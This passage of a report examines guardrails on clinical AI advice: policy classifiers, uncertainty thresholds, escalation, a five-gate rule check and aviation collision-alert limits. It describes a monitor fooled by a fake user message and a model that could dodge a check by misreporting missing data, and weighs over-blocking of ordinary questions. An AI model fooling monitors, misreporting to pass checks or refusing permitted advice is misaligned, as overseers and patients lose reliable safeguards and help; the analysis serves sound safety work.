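Much advice arrives as ordinary prose, which a learned classifier can check but a rule that checks data fields cannot. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails was an early system for this. It converts the user's message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the most similar examples that developers have stored, and follows the conversation script attached to them. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that assigns a prompt and a reply to categories of harm. Dong and colleagues note that its reliability is not guaranteed, because the verdict depends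 on how well the model interprets the categories.

Dong and colleagues say Llama Guard can be adapted to categories the user writes, whereas *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists every version from 2023 to 2025 as lacking that feature. Either way, a general list of harms would not help much with edoxaban, because "60 mg once daily" is an ordinary sentence and only the patient's record can show why the dose is wrong.

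Later classifiers apply rules supplied by the customer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that take a written policy and a piece of text and return a verdict with their reasoning. A hospital could change the policy without retraining the model. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) takes a similar approach and separates recognising a risk in the text from deciding what a particular product should block.

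OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. Its own systems often use small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs the slower review.

Applying a policy is harder than reading it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 policies written for 1,000 conversations to measure how often a model identified exactly the rules that a conversation broke. The first of its three levels had independent rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed the policy in invented terms that no model could have seen in training.

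| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The measure is strict, because the average conversation broke about six rules and a model that found five of them got no credit. A hospital mostly needs to know whether a recommendation breaks any rule, which is easier to determine, and stronger models have come out since. But the fall in the middle column is still a concern for medicine, where policies have many exceptions. A common error was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, even though other context showed that it did not apply. For example, a model might waive the kidney test "in an emergency" for a patient whose record only mentions a past visit to the emergency department.

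Zhang and colleagues partly remedied this by giving the larger gpt-oss-safeguard one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered. Its score in the middle column rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. A hospital that wants to use such a model should probably split its policy into separate questions first.

The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical guardrail that checks a response for safety, compliance and ethics. The guardrail uses whatever patient information and evidence it receives, and gives a reason for each verdict. Compliance includes staying within the limits of a role, so a system that prescribes without authority can fail even if the prescription is right.

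MedGuard labels a response safe only if the available information supports that label. It labels a response unsafe if missing or conflicting information leaves a serious concern unresolved. Like ClinGuard's rule, this would stop the edoxaban dose only if the guardrail treated the old kidney test as missing information.

The largest version reached an average F1 score of 87.4% on the developers' own benchmark. F1 combines the share of unsafe responses a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If both shares were 87.4%, the classifier would miss about one unsafe response in eight, and about one alarm in eight would be false.

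In one of the report's examples, a response recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL, and cites a US guideline that excludes patients above 190. The treatment may well be right, but the citation does not support it. A doctor might reasonably want to see the advice with the reference corrected, and a safe-or-unsafe label does not convey that.

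An attacker can also manipulate a classifier through the text it reads. Zabolotnii cites a red-team exercise on a system that halts a tool call if a language-model monitor rates its risk at 3 out of 10 or higher. A fake message in the user's name lowered the average rating of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below the threshold. Zabolotnii therefore treats a learned model's verdict as evidence that can lead to a review or a block but can never authorise an action by itself.

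### Uncertainty thresholds

A system can also withhold recommendations that are too likely to be wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to a 1970 paper in which Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, based on how much worse an error is than declining. If a wrong dose is ten times as bad as an unnecessary call to the pharmacist, the system should show a dose only when the chance of error is below one in ten.

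Researchers now call this selective prediction. The system computes an uncertainty score for each case and answers only if the score is at or below a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the two standard measures. Coverage is the probability that the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss on the cases it answers. If every error counts as a loss of 1, selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

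Suppose a dosing model makes 1,000 recommendations. It assigns high confidence to 500, of which 5 are wrong, and medium confidence to 300, of which 15 are wrong. It assigns low confidence to the other 200, of which 40 are wrong.

| What the system shows | Coverage | Wrong among those shown | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |
| High and medium confidence | 80% | 20 of 800 | 2.5% |
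| High confidence only | 50% | 5 of 500 | 1% |
| A random 80% | 80% | About 48 of 800 | 6% |

Each further cut removes more good advice. Dropping the low-confidence group removes 160 correct recommendations and 40 wrong ones. Dropping the medium group as well removes another 285 correct ones and 15 wrong ones. Under Chow's rule and the ten-to-one weighting above, the hospital should drop only the low-confidence group.

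A fall in wrong answers can be misleading when reported alone. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate without improving any decision. In the random row of the example, wrong answers fall from 60 to about 48 per 1,000 questions, although each answer shown is as likely to be wrong as before. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defines risk reduction as the proportional fall in accepted errors, and random withholding would score 20% on that measure. The paper also defines coverage and selective accuracy, which would show that the system answers fewer questions and is no more accurate on those it answers. A fair comparison of two methods therefore uses the same coverage for both.

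How well a threshold works depends on the uncertainty score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had small models check their own answers and used the result as a confidence score. When one model answered only the 80% of science questions with the highest confidence scores, its error rate was 27.1%, compared with 36.9% using a score based on the average likelihood of the words in the answer. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the gap was smaller (39.5% compared with 44.4%), and another likelihood score did better than both, at 37.5%. A hospital would have to test the score on its own kinds of cases.

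Even an accurate confidence score doesn't determine whether a recommendation is permitted. The model could be 99% confident in 60 mg of edoxaban because most patients like this one have stable kidneys. That could be a fair estimate for the group, but the hospital doesn't allow the system to send the ward doctor any dose without a recent kidney test. High confidence also doesn't show that the doctor's licence is valid or that the system may recommend this drug at all.

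Dixon separates the model's reported confidence from the organisation's trust in the model, and bases trust mainly on outside validation. In Zabolotnii's scheme, low confidence may restrict what a system may do, but high confidence never exempts it from another check. If months of records showed that confident recommendations without a recent test were nearly always right, that would be a reason for the people responsible to revise the rule, but not for the model to override it in the meantime.

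### What the system does with the verdict

Once the checks have run, the system can allow the recommendation, revise it, withhold it or escalate the case. Malomgré and Simoens include all four options in their enforcement layer, which revises a proposal by returning it to the model with a hint about what to fix. Guardrails AI can automate revision by writing a corrective prompt and checking the new answer.

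Revision needs a limit because repeated attempts can get a bad answer past the check. If a check misses 5% of bad answers and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad answers gets through is about 40%. Zabolotnii's design gives each proposal a fixed number of retries, after which the system can only escalate, defer or stop.

How a system withholds a recommendation can affect whether the user still gets guidance. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested guardrails that block a dangerous medical question before the model sees it. The standard refusal scored zero for clinical helpfulness because it contained no guidance. The model itself could have declined and explained what to do instead.

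It also matters whether the missing information can be obtained. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, distinguish asking for one more fact from handing the case to a clinician. They gave three models 50 synthetic patients, each at four stages of completeness, and let the models choose between diagnosing, asking and deferring. The models' choices differed in 137 of the 200 situations. One model, Qwen, asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had everything on file.

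Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two options, to diagnose or abstain, and it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With the third option, 14 of the wrong diagnoses became correct ones or referrals, but Qwen lost 43 of the correct ones. The overall rate of wrong diagnoses fell by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The patients were synthetic and Qwen could ask only once, so the result is weak evidence about a real ward. It does give a hospital a reason to write down when the system must request a test and when it must call someone, rather than leave that choice entirely to the model.

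*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) describes a system in which recommendations to the public and to emergency services go through a policy filter, an uncertainty estimate and two consistency checks. If confidence is too low or a recommendation breaks a rule, the case must go to a municipal operator, along with the model version, the data sources and the uncertainty estimate.

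Tallam defines escalation for AI agents as a pause that ends only after a person or another higher authority replies. A doctor can still prescribe during the pause, so the screen should show that a pharmacist has the case and when to expect an answer.

Zabolotnii adds that review is an option only while a qualified reviewer can finish it in time. If nobody can, the system defers or stops, and it never treats silence as approval. An approval covers only the facts the reviewer saw. If the pharmacist approves 60 mg and a new creatinine result arrives before the ward doctor opens the message, the approval lapses and the dose goes through the checks again.

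## How much unsafe advice do such checks stop?

Rule-based checks can stop nearly every answer that breaks their own rules. There is much less evidence on how much dangerous advice they stop, and it suggests they miss a lot. In the most detailed experiment, Wu and colleagues put the same check around five language models and had a doctor judge a sample of the results.

### One answer through five gates

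In this system, the model fills in a form called a safety card alongside each answer. On the card it states what type of answer it is giving (general education, for instance, or a treatment recommendation), how confident it is, what information is missing, and which patient's record it looked up. Software then applies 15 fixed rules to the answer, the card and the facts of the case. The rules sit in five gates:

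- The schema gate checks that the card is complete and in the right format.
- The authority gate keeps diagnoses and treatment recommendations away from patients. It also searches the text for doses or diagnoses that don't match the type of answer on the card.
- The completeness gate forbids a treatment recommendation if the card lists missing information. Other rules in this gate cover low confidence, contradictory facts and outdated data.
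- The tool gate checks that the model looked up the right patient, and that at least one source it looked up supports any treatment recommendation.
- The metamorphic gate compares answers to two versions of the same case. Removing information, for example, should not make the answer more specific. This gate works only when such pairs exist, which on a ward they normally would not.

Suppose the model is advising the ward doctor about the edoxaban patient. It writes "Start edoxaban 60 mg once daily", labels this as general education, and lists a recent creatinine result as missing. The schema gate passes the card because its format is correct. The authority gate flags it because an answer labelled as education contains a dose. The completeness gate passes it because its ban covers only treatment recommendations. The verdict is "repair", and the software sends the model an instruction about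 the rule it broke.

The model relabels its answer as a treatment recommendation, and the completeness gate flags it because information is missing. On its second and last attempt, the model outputs a request for a new kidney test instead of a dose. The request passes every gate, the verdict is "allow", and the doctor sees the request.

If the second attempt had failed too, the verdict would have become "escalate", and the user would have seen a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider". If the model looked up the wrong patient, the software applies the fourth verdict, "block", without attempting a repair.

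The model could also have passed the completeness gate by deleting creatinine from its list of missing information. The rule on outdated data might still have caught the dose, provided the software could detect that the result was old. But the ban on recommending treatment when information is missing depends on the model listing what is missing. *ClinGuard*, which also has five gates, relies less on the model's output. Its rules use vital signs, orders and records of the drugs given, so a hospital could define unstable circulation as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes, and the software could check the patient's data for it.

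### With and without a clinician to take over

Wu and colleagues first tested the check on 200 synthetic scenarios covering eight kinds of harm, including missed emergencies, medication errors and invented clinical facts. A "violation" is an answer that breaks at least one rule. In the "handoff" condition, the fixed message replaced any answer the check had blocked or escalated. In the condition without handoff, the researchers scored the original answer as if it had gone to the user anyway. These are the results for the version of the check that attempts repairs:

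| Model | Violations with no check | Violations with check and handoff | Answers delivered with handoff | Violations with check but no handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 3.0% | 21.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 65.5% | 34.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.0% | 88.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 2.0% |

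With the handoff in place, the five models look about equally safe to the user, but for Qwen this is because the system withholds nearly four answers in five. At these rates, the imagined hospital group with 10,000 recommendations a day would refer about 50 cases a day to clinicians if it used Sonnet and about 7,850 if it used Qwen. More structured repair prompts raised Qwen's delivered share to 51.5%, which would still leave almost half the cases for staff. A second set of 200 scenarios, based on real hospital records, gave similar results. Violation rates ranged from 14.0% to 72.5% without the check and were at most 3.5% with repairs and a handoff.

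Wu and colleagues attribute the differences in the last column to how often repairs succeed. Qwen often produced badly formatted cards, and only 5 of its 103 repairs worked, compared with 21 of 22 for Sonnet. This explanation doesn't fit Llama, which also succeeded in 21 of 22 repairs but had a violation rate of 34.5% without the handoff. The check blocked 69 of Llama's 200 answers for a wrong patient identifier, the only error that triggers a block in this version, and the software doesn't try to repair blocked answers.

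The researchers call the condition without handoff an engineering test rather than a model of real deployment. A hospital with no clinician on duty could still withhold answers that fail the check, but the user would then have nobody to ask.

The largest test used 2,935 scenarios drawn from 645 patient encounters at three US hospitals. Without the check, Llama 3.1 70B broke a rule in 24.9% of them. With the check alone, the rate was 2.4%. With the check and handoff, it was 0.0%, and the system delivered 98.0% of answers. The smaller Llama model also reached 0.0%, but delivered only about 36% of its answers. The rate stayed at 0.0% when the researchers removed important clinical data from the scenarios, and when they added text in which a clinician pressed the model to override the rules.

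Finding no violations in 2,935 cases puts the true rate below about 0.1% by the rule of three, or below about 0.5% if all scenarios drawn from one encounter count as a single case. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the check. A version that could only block answers, not repair them, withheld 8.7% of them and also reached a violation rate of 0.0%. Blocking 8.7% of answers cannot by itself remove violations from 24.9% of them. The main paper does not explain the remaining difference of about 16 percentage points. The model may have answered differently when the check was attached.

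### What counts as a violation

The same rules determine which answers the check withholds and which count as violations. If an answer still breaks a rule after repair, the user gets the preset message, which is written to comply. A system that replied "Please consult your healthcare provider" to every question could therefore also have a violation rate near zero. A near-zero rate with the handoff shows that the software enforces its rules reliably, but not that the rules identify dangerous advice. Koch similarly calls a badly placed runtime rule a design failure even if it executes correctly.

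The figures without the handoff, in the last column of the table, are nearly as circular, because they mostly reflect how often the check withheld an answer. Wu and colleagues also report a "strict" rate, which counts every blocked or escalated answer as a violation. In 11 of the 15 combinations of model and check on the synthetic set, the rate without handoff equals the strict rate.

For Qwen on the synthetic set, 88 of the 153 recorded violations were badly formatted cards, and a card with a missing bracket can still accompany excellent advice. For the small Llama, 115 of 136 violations came from the tool gate, which covers recommendations without looked-up evidence and wrong patient identifiers, a plainly dangerous error. The paper's breakdown by gate leaves out the completeness gate, which matters most for the edoxaban patient, so it doesn't show how often models tried to recommend treatment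 with information missing.

The fine-tuning experiment shows that a model's violation rate can rise sharply even if its clinical quality doesn't decline. Hospitals and vendors often train open models further before using them, so the researchers trained the small Llama on 1,920 examples with correct safety cards. Measured without the check, its violation rate rose on all three benchmarks, including from 12.7% to 51.0% on one that uses tasks in electronic health records. The training had disrupted the model's ability to write cards in the required format, but by the researchers' account its clinical reasoning stayed intact. Adding 400 examples of correct formatting brought the rate down to 4.7%.

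With the check on, violations stayed at or below 1.7% throughout. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the check still works when the model gets worse. That is true of this kind of deterioration, which the schema gate is designed to detect. If training had made the model worse at reading blood tests but left it able to fill in cards perfectly, the violation rate might not have changed.

A test on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations written by doctors, distinguishes safety from answer quality more directly. With the check, the small Llama had a violation rate of 0.0% both before and after fine-tuning. A different model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers against separate criteria and gave average scores between 0.02 and 0.07, where 1 is full marks. The researchers attribute the low scores to the small model and not to the check. That may be right, but users would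 still have received very poor help. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers the system delivered from under 10% to 64.3%, but it raised the quality score by only 0.022.

Other developers test their checks in ways that make success more likely. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) lists four systems that enforce rules on AI agents and notes that each came with its own benchmark. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a guardrail that revises or blocks replies from patient-advice chatbots according to risk scores, and it seems to report its safety results partly in those same scores. *EndoGov* (2026), on software that grades the risk of endometrial cancer, warns that a rule applied to the final label can reduce violations without showing whether the system correctly identified the underlying finding.

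### What the doctor found

Wu and colleagues then asked one emergency physician to review 50 results from the large Llama with the check attached. The check had allowed 30 of them and withheld 20. The physician saw the patient's details, the question and the final output, but not the verdict or the safety card.

Of the 30 delivered answers, the physician rated 5 as potentially harmful, and 2 of those as catastrophic. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug. None of the 15 rules covers mistakes like these. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a theoretical paper on when people can justifiably rely on AI systems, makes the general point that a safeguard can base its decision only on information it observes. If the model misreads a potassium level and fills in the card to match, the card won't show the error.

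The physician rated none of the 20 withheld cases as harmful but marked all 20 as missing critical information. These ratings are unsurprising, because the physician saw the instruction to consult a provider, not the withheld answer. The pilot therefore does not show whether the check stopped serious errors or good answers with badly completed cards.

The published figures don't show directly how much unsafe advice the check stopped, but they allow a rough upper estimate. The system delivered about 2,876 answers in the largest test. If 5 in 30 of them were potentially harmful, as in the sample, about 480 were. The version that could only block answers withheld about 255. Even if all 255 were dangerous, the check would have stopped only about a third of all dangerous answers, delivered or withheld. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the harmful share runs from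 7.3% to 33.6%, so this upper estimate could be anywhere from a fifth to just over half. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the withheld answers likely had faults only in their cards.

These results all depend on one physician's judgement. The researchers describe the pilot as exploratory and note that even trained expert panels often disagree about such ratings. A second reviewer might have found, for example, two or eight harmful answers among the 30.

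Larger reviews of other systems have found lower rates of harmful advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which an expert panel judged 42 of 1,000 outputs at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Wu and colleagues built their scenarios around known kinds of harm, which may partly explain their higher figure of one in six. The systems and definitions also differ, so the comparison shows only that their figure should not be taken as typical.

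The gap between compliance and safety also appears in routine care. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya. The AI's guidance on managing the patient agreed with local guidelines in all but 14 records, but physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115. So at least 101 records contained a harmful recommendation even though the management guidance followed the guidelines. A check that only compared that guidance with the guidelines would have passed them.

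### Narrow checks that worked

Checks look more effective when they target one precisely defined error and someone other than the software decides whether it occurred. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) tested one such check on reports of suspected side effects. The drug company GSK receives many of these reports in Japanese, and the researchers trained a language model to summarize them in English. A summary that names the wrong drug could hide a real danger or suggest a false one.

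The main guardrail uses drug dictionaries to find every drug named in the Japanese report and in the English summary. If a name appears in only one of them, the software holds the summary for correction or human review. Safety experts had already marked the errors in the summaries. In a random sample of 20 cases, the guardrail caught every drug name that the experts said the model had invented.

The guardrail succeeded, but at a narrow task. It can miss a misspelled drug name if the summary also contains the correct spelling. A similar check on the names of side effects flagged many mismatches even in human translations, perhaps because those names often contain ordinary words. Even if the guardrail caught every wrong drug name, most of the summaries would still have had other problems. The experts judged only 73 of 210 to be clinically accurate, and 149 had a wrong or missing side effect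 or outcome. The model was small and is now old, so these error rates are weak evidence about current models.

Hakim and colleagues also tried using the model's uncertainty about each word to direct reviewers to likely mistakes, but more accurate summaries tended to have higher uncertainty scores. The researchers suggest that the model may have been more confident in the cases it was more likely to get wrong. A hospital that withheld the least certain text from such a model could therefore withhold the better summaries.

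*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, an Amazon Pharmacy system that rewrites doctors' prescriptions as clear directions for patients. Its guardrails stop it if, for example, the frequency is missing or the directions conflict with a drug database. A technician then writes the directions unaided. A pharmacist reviews the directions whether or not MEDIC stops. Amazon Pharmacy tested the guardrails on an outcome that the software did not control, the number of "near misses", meaning errors that a pharmacist caught before they reached a patient.

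Near misses related to directions fell by 33% after MEDIC replaced an older system, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy could have contributed. An offline test on 1,200 prescriptions shows the guardrails' effect more clearly. A rival model without these guardrails, trained on 1.5 million examples, produced about 1.5 times as many potential near misses as MEDIC. But MEDIC produced no directions for roughly a fifth of the prescriptions, and on the rest the rival made only 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. MEDIC's overall advantage therefore came from withholding directions in the hard cases.

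### A perfect score in a trial

In *Safety and User Experience* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025), the guardrails scored 100% with real users. The researchers worked for Woebot Health, which made a mental-health chatbot with scripted replies. In late 2023, they randomly assigned 160 adults to spend two weeks using either the scripted version or one with a language model. The trial excluded people with recent suicide attempts or active suicide plans.

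In the generative version, one classifier looked for messages suggesting that users might harm themselves or others, and kept those messages from reaching the language model. Another redirected users who went off topic. The model's instructions prohibited diagnosis and medical advice, and software checked its replies for banned words and correct formatting before users saw them.

After the trial, two members of the study team, both company staff, checked each of the 2,207 generated replies against the company's own rules. A reply failed if it gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language, or answered an off-topic question. All of the replies passed, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.14%.

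The team did not want four of the replies that passed. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. In the fourth case, a user said only that they felt "hungover", and the chatbot answered that heavy drinking "can mean having a good time and creating memories". No rule prohibited that answer, though it was a poor one for a mental-health product to give a user it knew nothing about.

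The trial also can't show how many bad replies the guardrails stopped, because no group used the same language model without them. If the model had never tried to give a diagnosis, the rule against diagnosis would have scored 100% even though it blocked nothing. Campellone and colleagues suggest a study that removes the layers one at a time to measure what each contributes.

### When doctors define the danger

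A better test has people label the dangerous cases independently, then counts how many dangerous and harmless cases the check stops. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* does this for guardrails on medical questions. A small version of Llama Guard blocked 98.6% of 1,100 high-risk questions, but also 7.4% of 1,000 ordinary clinical ones. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked fewer of both, 46.0% of the high-risk questions and 0.2% of the ordinary ones. If one question in 100 were high-risk, Llama Guard would block about seven ordinary questions for every dangerous one. Wu and colleagues could not calculate this ratio for their check, because nobody judged the answers it withheld.

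Results can be much worse on messages from real patients. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians, who did not see the AI results, identified 165 messages that described a hazard, such as a possible overdose or a pregnancy complication. The study tested the same kinds of tool that filter a model's advice, but the task was to spot urgent messages from patients.

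Rules based on keywords and patterns caught 10 of the 165 hazards, or 6.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, told to err on the side of caution, caught 49 and 53. A simple statistical classifier caught 160, but it also flagged 1,665 of the 1,835 harmless messages. The researchers then tested hundreds of combinations, including one with four layers of guardrails taken from published assurance frameworks. None caught at least 80% of hazards while clearing at least 80% of harmless messages, the standard they had set for use without a physician.

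The same tools performed far better on scenarios that physicians had scripted. When Claude and GPT-5.5 could consult similar labelled examples, both caught all 27 hazards in the scripted set, but they caught 36 and 43 of the 165 in the real messages. Real patients wrote in simpler and much more colloquial language than the physicians had used in their scenarios. Experts also wrote the original cases that GPT-5.2 expanded into Wu and colleagues' synthetic scenarios, so their check may perform differently on real notes and questions from a ward.

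## When does withholding advice cause harm?

Withholding advice causes harm when the user needs it and nothing else supplies it in time. The best-documented example is in aviation, where airliners have long carried a system that gives pilots urgent advice but is designed to withhold some of it near the ground. Investigators have examined a crash in which the withheld advice might have saved 67 people.

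### An adviser that goes quiet near the ground

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, uses radio signals to track nearby aircraft. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in a booklet on the system that its alerts depend mainly on how soon two aircraft will be closest to each other:

time to closest approach (seconds) = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

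Two aircraft five miles apart and closing at 600 knots could collide in 30 seconds. If they are close in altitude, or soon will be, TCAS can give the pilots two kinds of advice. A traffic advisory prompts them to look for the other aircraft by highlighting it on a display and playing the words "Traffic, traffic". An avoidance command, officially called a "resolution advisory", gives them a vertical manoeuvre, such as "Climb" or "Descend". Airlines train crews to follow avoidance commands immediately, but TCAS is still decision support because the pilots usually fly the aircraft themselves.

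The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, even after counting the few it causes. But its designers did not try to maximize the number of warnings. Collision-avoidance systems from the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged tests, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that these systems would raise so many unnecessary alarms around busy airports that crews would stop believing them.

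TCAS therefore waits longer before alerting at low altitude. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, it gives a traffic advisory about 40 seconds before closest approach and a command at about 25 seconds. Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground, the figures are 25 and 15 seconds. Closer to the ground, it withholds some advice altogether. A draft circular, FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, lists the limits:

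| Height above ground | What TCAS II withholds | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,450 feet | "Increase descent" | The aircraft could hit the ground |
| Below 1,100 feet | "Descend" | The aircraft could hit the ground |
| Below 1,000 feet | All avoidance commands | Too many unnecessary alarms |
| Below 500 feet | The spoken traffic advisory (the display may still show it) | Too many unnecessary alarms |

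The first two limits follow from the manoeuvres' descent rates. "Increase descent" calls for 2,500 feet per minute, which would bring an aircraft at 1,450 feet to the ground in about 35 seconds. An ordinary "Descend" calls for 1,500 feet per minute, which from 1,100 feet takes 44 seconds.

The height below which the system gives no commands is 900 feet when the aircraft is descending and 1,100 feet when it is climbing. With a single limit of 1,000 feet, an aircraft flying level near that height could lose and regain its commands every few seconds. A hospital rule with a single cut-off has the same weakness if a patient's test results hover around it.

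TCAS often replaces the advice it withholds. If a "Descend" command is active when the aircraft passes 1,100 feet, TCAS changes it to "Do not climb", which keeps the part of the advice that is still safe. Some aircraft cannot climb further at their maximum altitude, so their systems replace "Climb" with "Do not descend" or "Descend".

Stall, windshear and terrain warnings also take priority over TCAS, which goes silent and stops giving avoidance commands until ten seconds after the warning ends. This keeps the crew from hearing "Descend" just after a warning about the ground.

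All of this depends on TCAS having the right height. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II RA at Very Low Altitude* (2007) reports an avoidance command at about 100 feet, where TCAS should have given none. The cause appeared to be a malfunction in the data from the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. TCAS shuts down if it loses that input, but a believable wrong value may not trigger the shutdown. An error in the other direction could suppress a command that the crew needs. (EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, gives 1,550 feet as the first limit in the table, where the FAA gives 1,450.)

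### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet with 64 people on board was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. A US Army helicopter with a crew of three was flying down the Potomac River towards the jet's path. The two aircraft collided about 300 feet above the water, and everyone on board both died.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the jet's pilots heard "Traffic. Traffic." at a height of 448 feet, 19 seconds before the collision. The aircraft were about one nautical mile apart and closing at about 200 knots, which left 18 seconds by the formula above.

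TCAS gave no avoidance command because the jet had already descended through 900 feet. Under the rules for the next height band up, it would have given one about 15 seconds before the collision. TCAS also stops playing traffic advisories aloud below 400 feet on descent. At its rate of descent, the jet passed that height about six seconds after the crew heard the advisory.

The remaining advice was of little use. It did not include the helicopter's position, so the pilots would have had to find the right symbol on a display and then search the night sky. FAA guidance cited by the NTSB allows about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger, decide, act and wait for the aircraft to respond. That left about six seconds to find the helicopter. The pilots were flying a demanding approach by hand, and their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic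 advisory alone. The cockpit recorder captured no discussion of the warning.

A different suppression rule could have removed even that warning. TCAS ignores aircraft on the ground, and it treats an aircraft with an older type of transponder as on the ground if it is less than 360 feet up. The helicopter was at about 280 feet, but its crew had switched from the older signals to a newer type about eight minutes before the crash, against their unit's procedures. If they hadn't, the jet's crew would probably have heard no warning.

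The helicopter had no TCAS. Its pilots carried tablets with a traffic app that could have displayed an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but the tablets had no audio connection to their helmets. Other pilots in the battalion told investigators that they did not watch their tablets at low altitude because flying took all their attention. Nobody had withheld the advice, but the pilots probably never saw it.

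The NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed but could not prevent the collision because of its activation criteria and height limits. It thought the crew would probably have obeyed an avoidance command, and that this might have prevented the crash. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) also attributes the crash to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. The published helicopter route, for instance, could leave only about 75 feet of vertical separation between a helicopter and a jet landing on that runway.

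### A limit that outlasted its reason

The original limits on avoidance commands were introduced because aircraft waiting on the ground to take off were triggering commands in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which can prevent many of these false alarms directly. The NTSB found that nobody had adjusted the limits to account for this.

For the investigation, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment, running each version at least 100 times with varied tracking errors. It counted a near-collision when the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. ACAS Xa is the planned successor to TCAS for airliners, and ACAS Xr is a helicopter version still in development.

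| Equipment in the simulation | Result compared with the existing TCAS II |
|---|---|
| TCAS II, with commands allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of a near-collision more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa, with its current height limits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, but still no avoidance command |
| ACAS Xa, with commands allowed down to 300 feet | Risk more than 90% lower |
| Existing TCAS II on the jet, ACAS Xr on the helicopter | Risk more than 50% lower |

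ACAS Xa, in the second row, has better algorithms than TCAS but the same height limits, so it would have withheld the same command. Similarly, if a hospital installs a better model but keeps its old filter, the filter could still block the same advice.

The simulations do not show that 300 feet is the right limit everywhere. They replayed one encounter known to end in a collision and assumed that pilots obeyed each initial command after five seconds. They did not measure how many unnecessary commands a lower limit would produce during ordinary landings. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate whether lower limits are feasible, and to require them only if they prove safe. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) describes the existing limits as a trade-off against nuisance alerts.

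The same accident shows why designers worry about unnecessary alerts. The controller's own collision alarm went off 26 seconds before impact, and he contacted the helicopter about six seconds later, after finishing an exchange with another aircraft. The alarm could be heard in the background of 18 tower transmissions in the half hour before the crash. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of such alarms are nuisance alerts, and warns that frequent nuisance alerts can dull controllers' responses to critical ones. It recommended that the alarms indicate how serious each conflict is, so controllers can tell which ones need immediate action.

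Designers can also reduce unwanted alerts without suppressing useful ones. FAA studies estimate that ACAS Xa improves safety by 20% while producing 65% fewer alerts overall. Another option is to change what triggers the alerts. SESAR JU, a European partnership for air traffic research, studied autopilots that level off more gently as they approach their assigned altitude. It assumed that pilots in Europe currently get one unwanted avoidance command per 1,600 flight hours, and estimated that the change would reduce this to one per 50,000, though with side effects in some unusual encounters.

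### A near-absolute block on a drug combination

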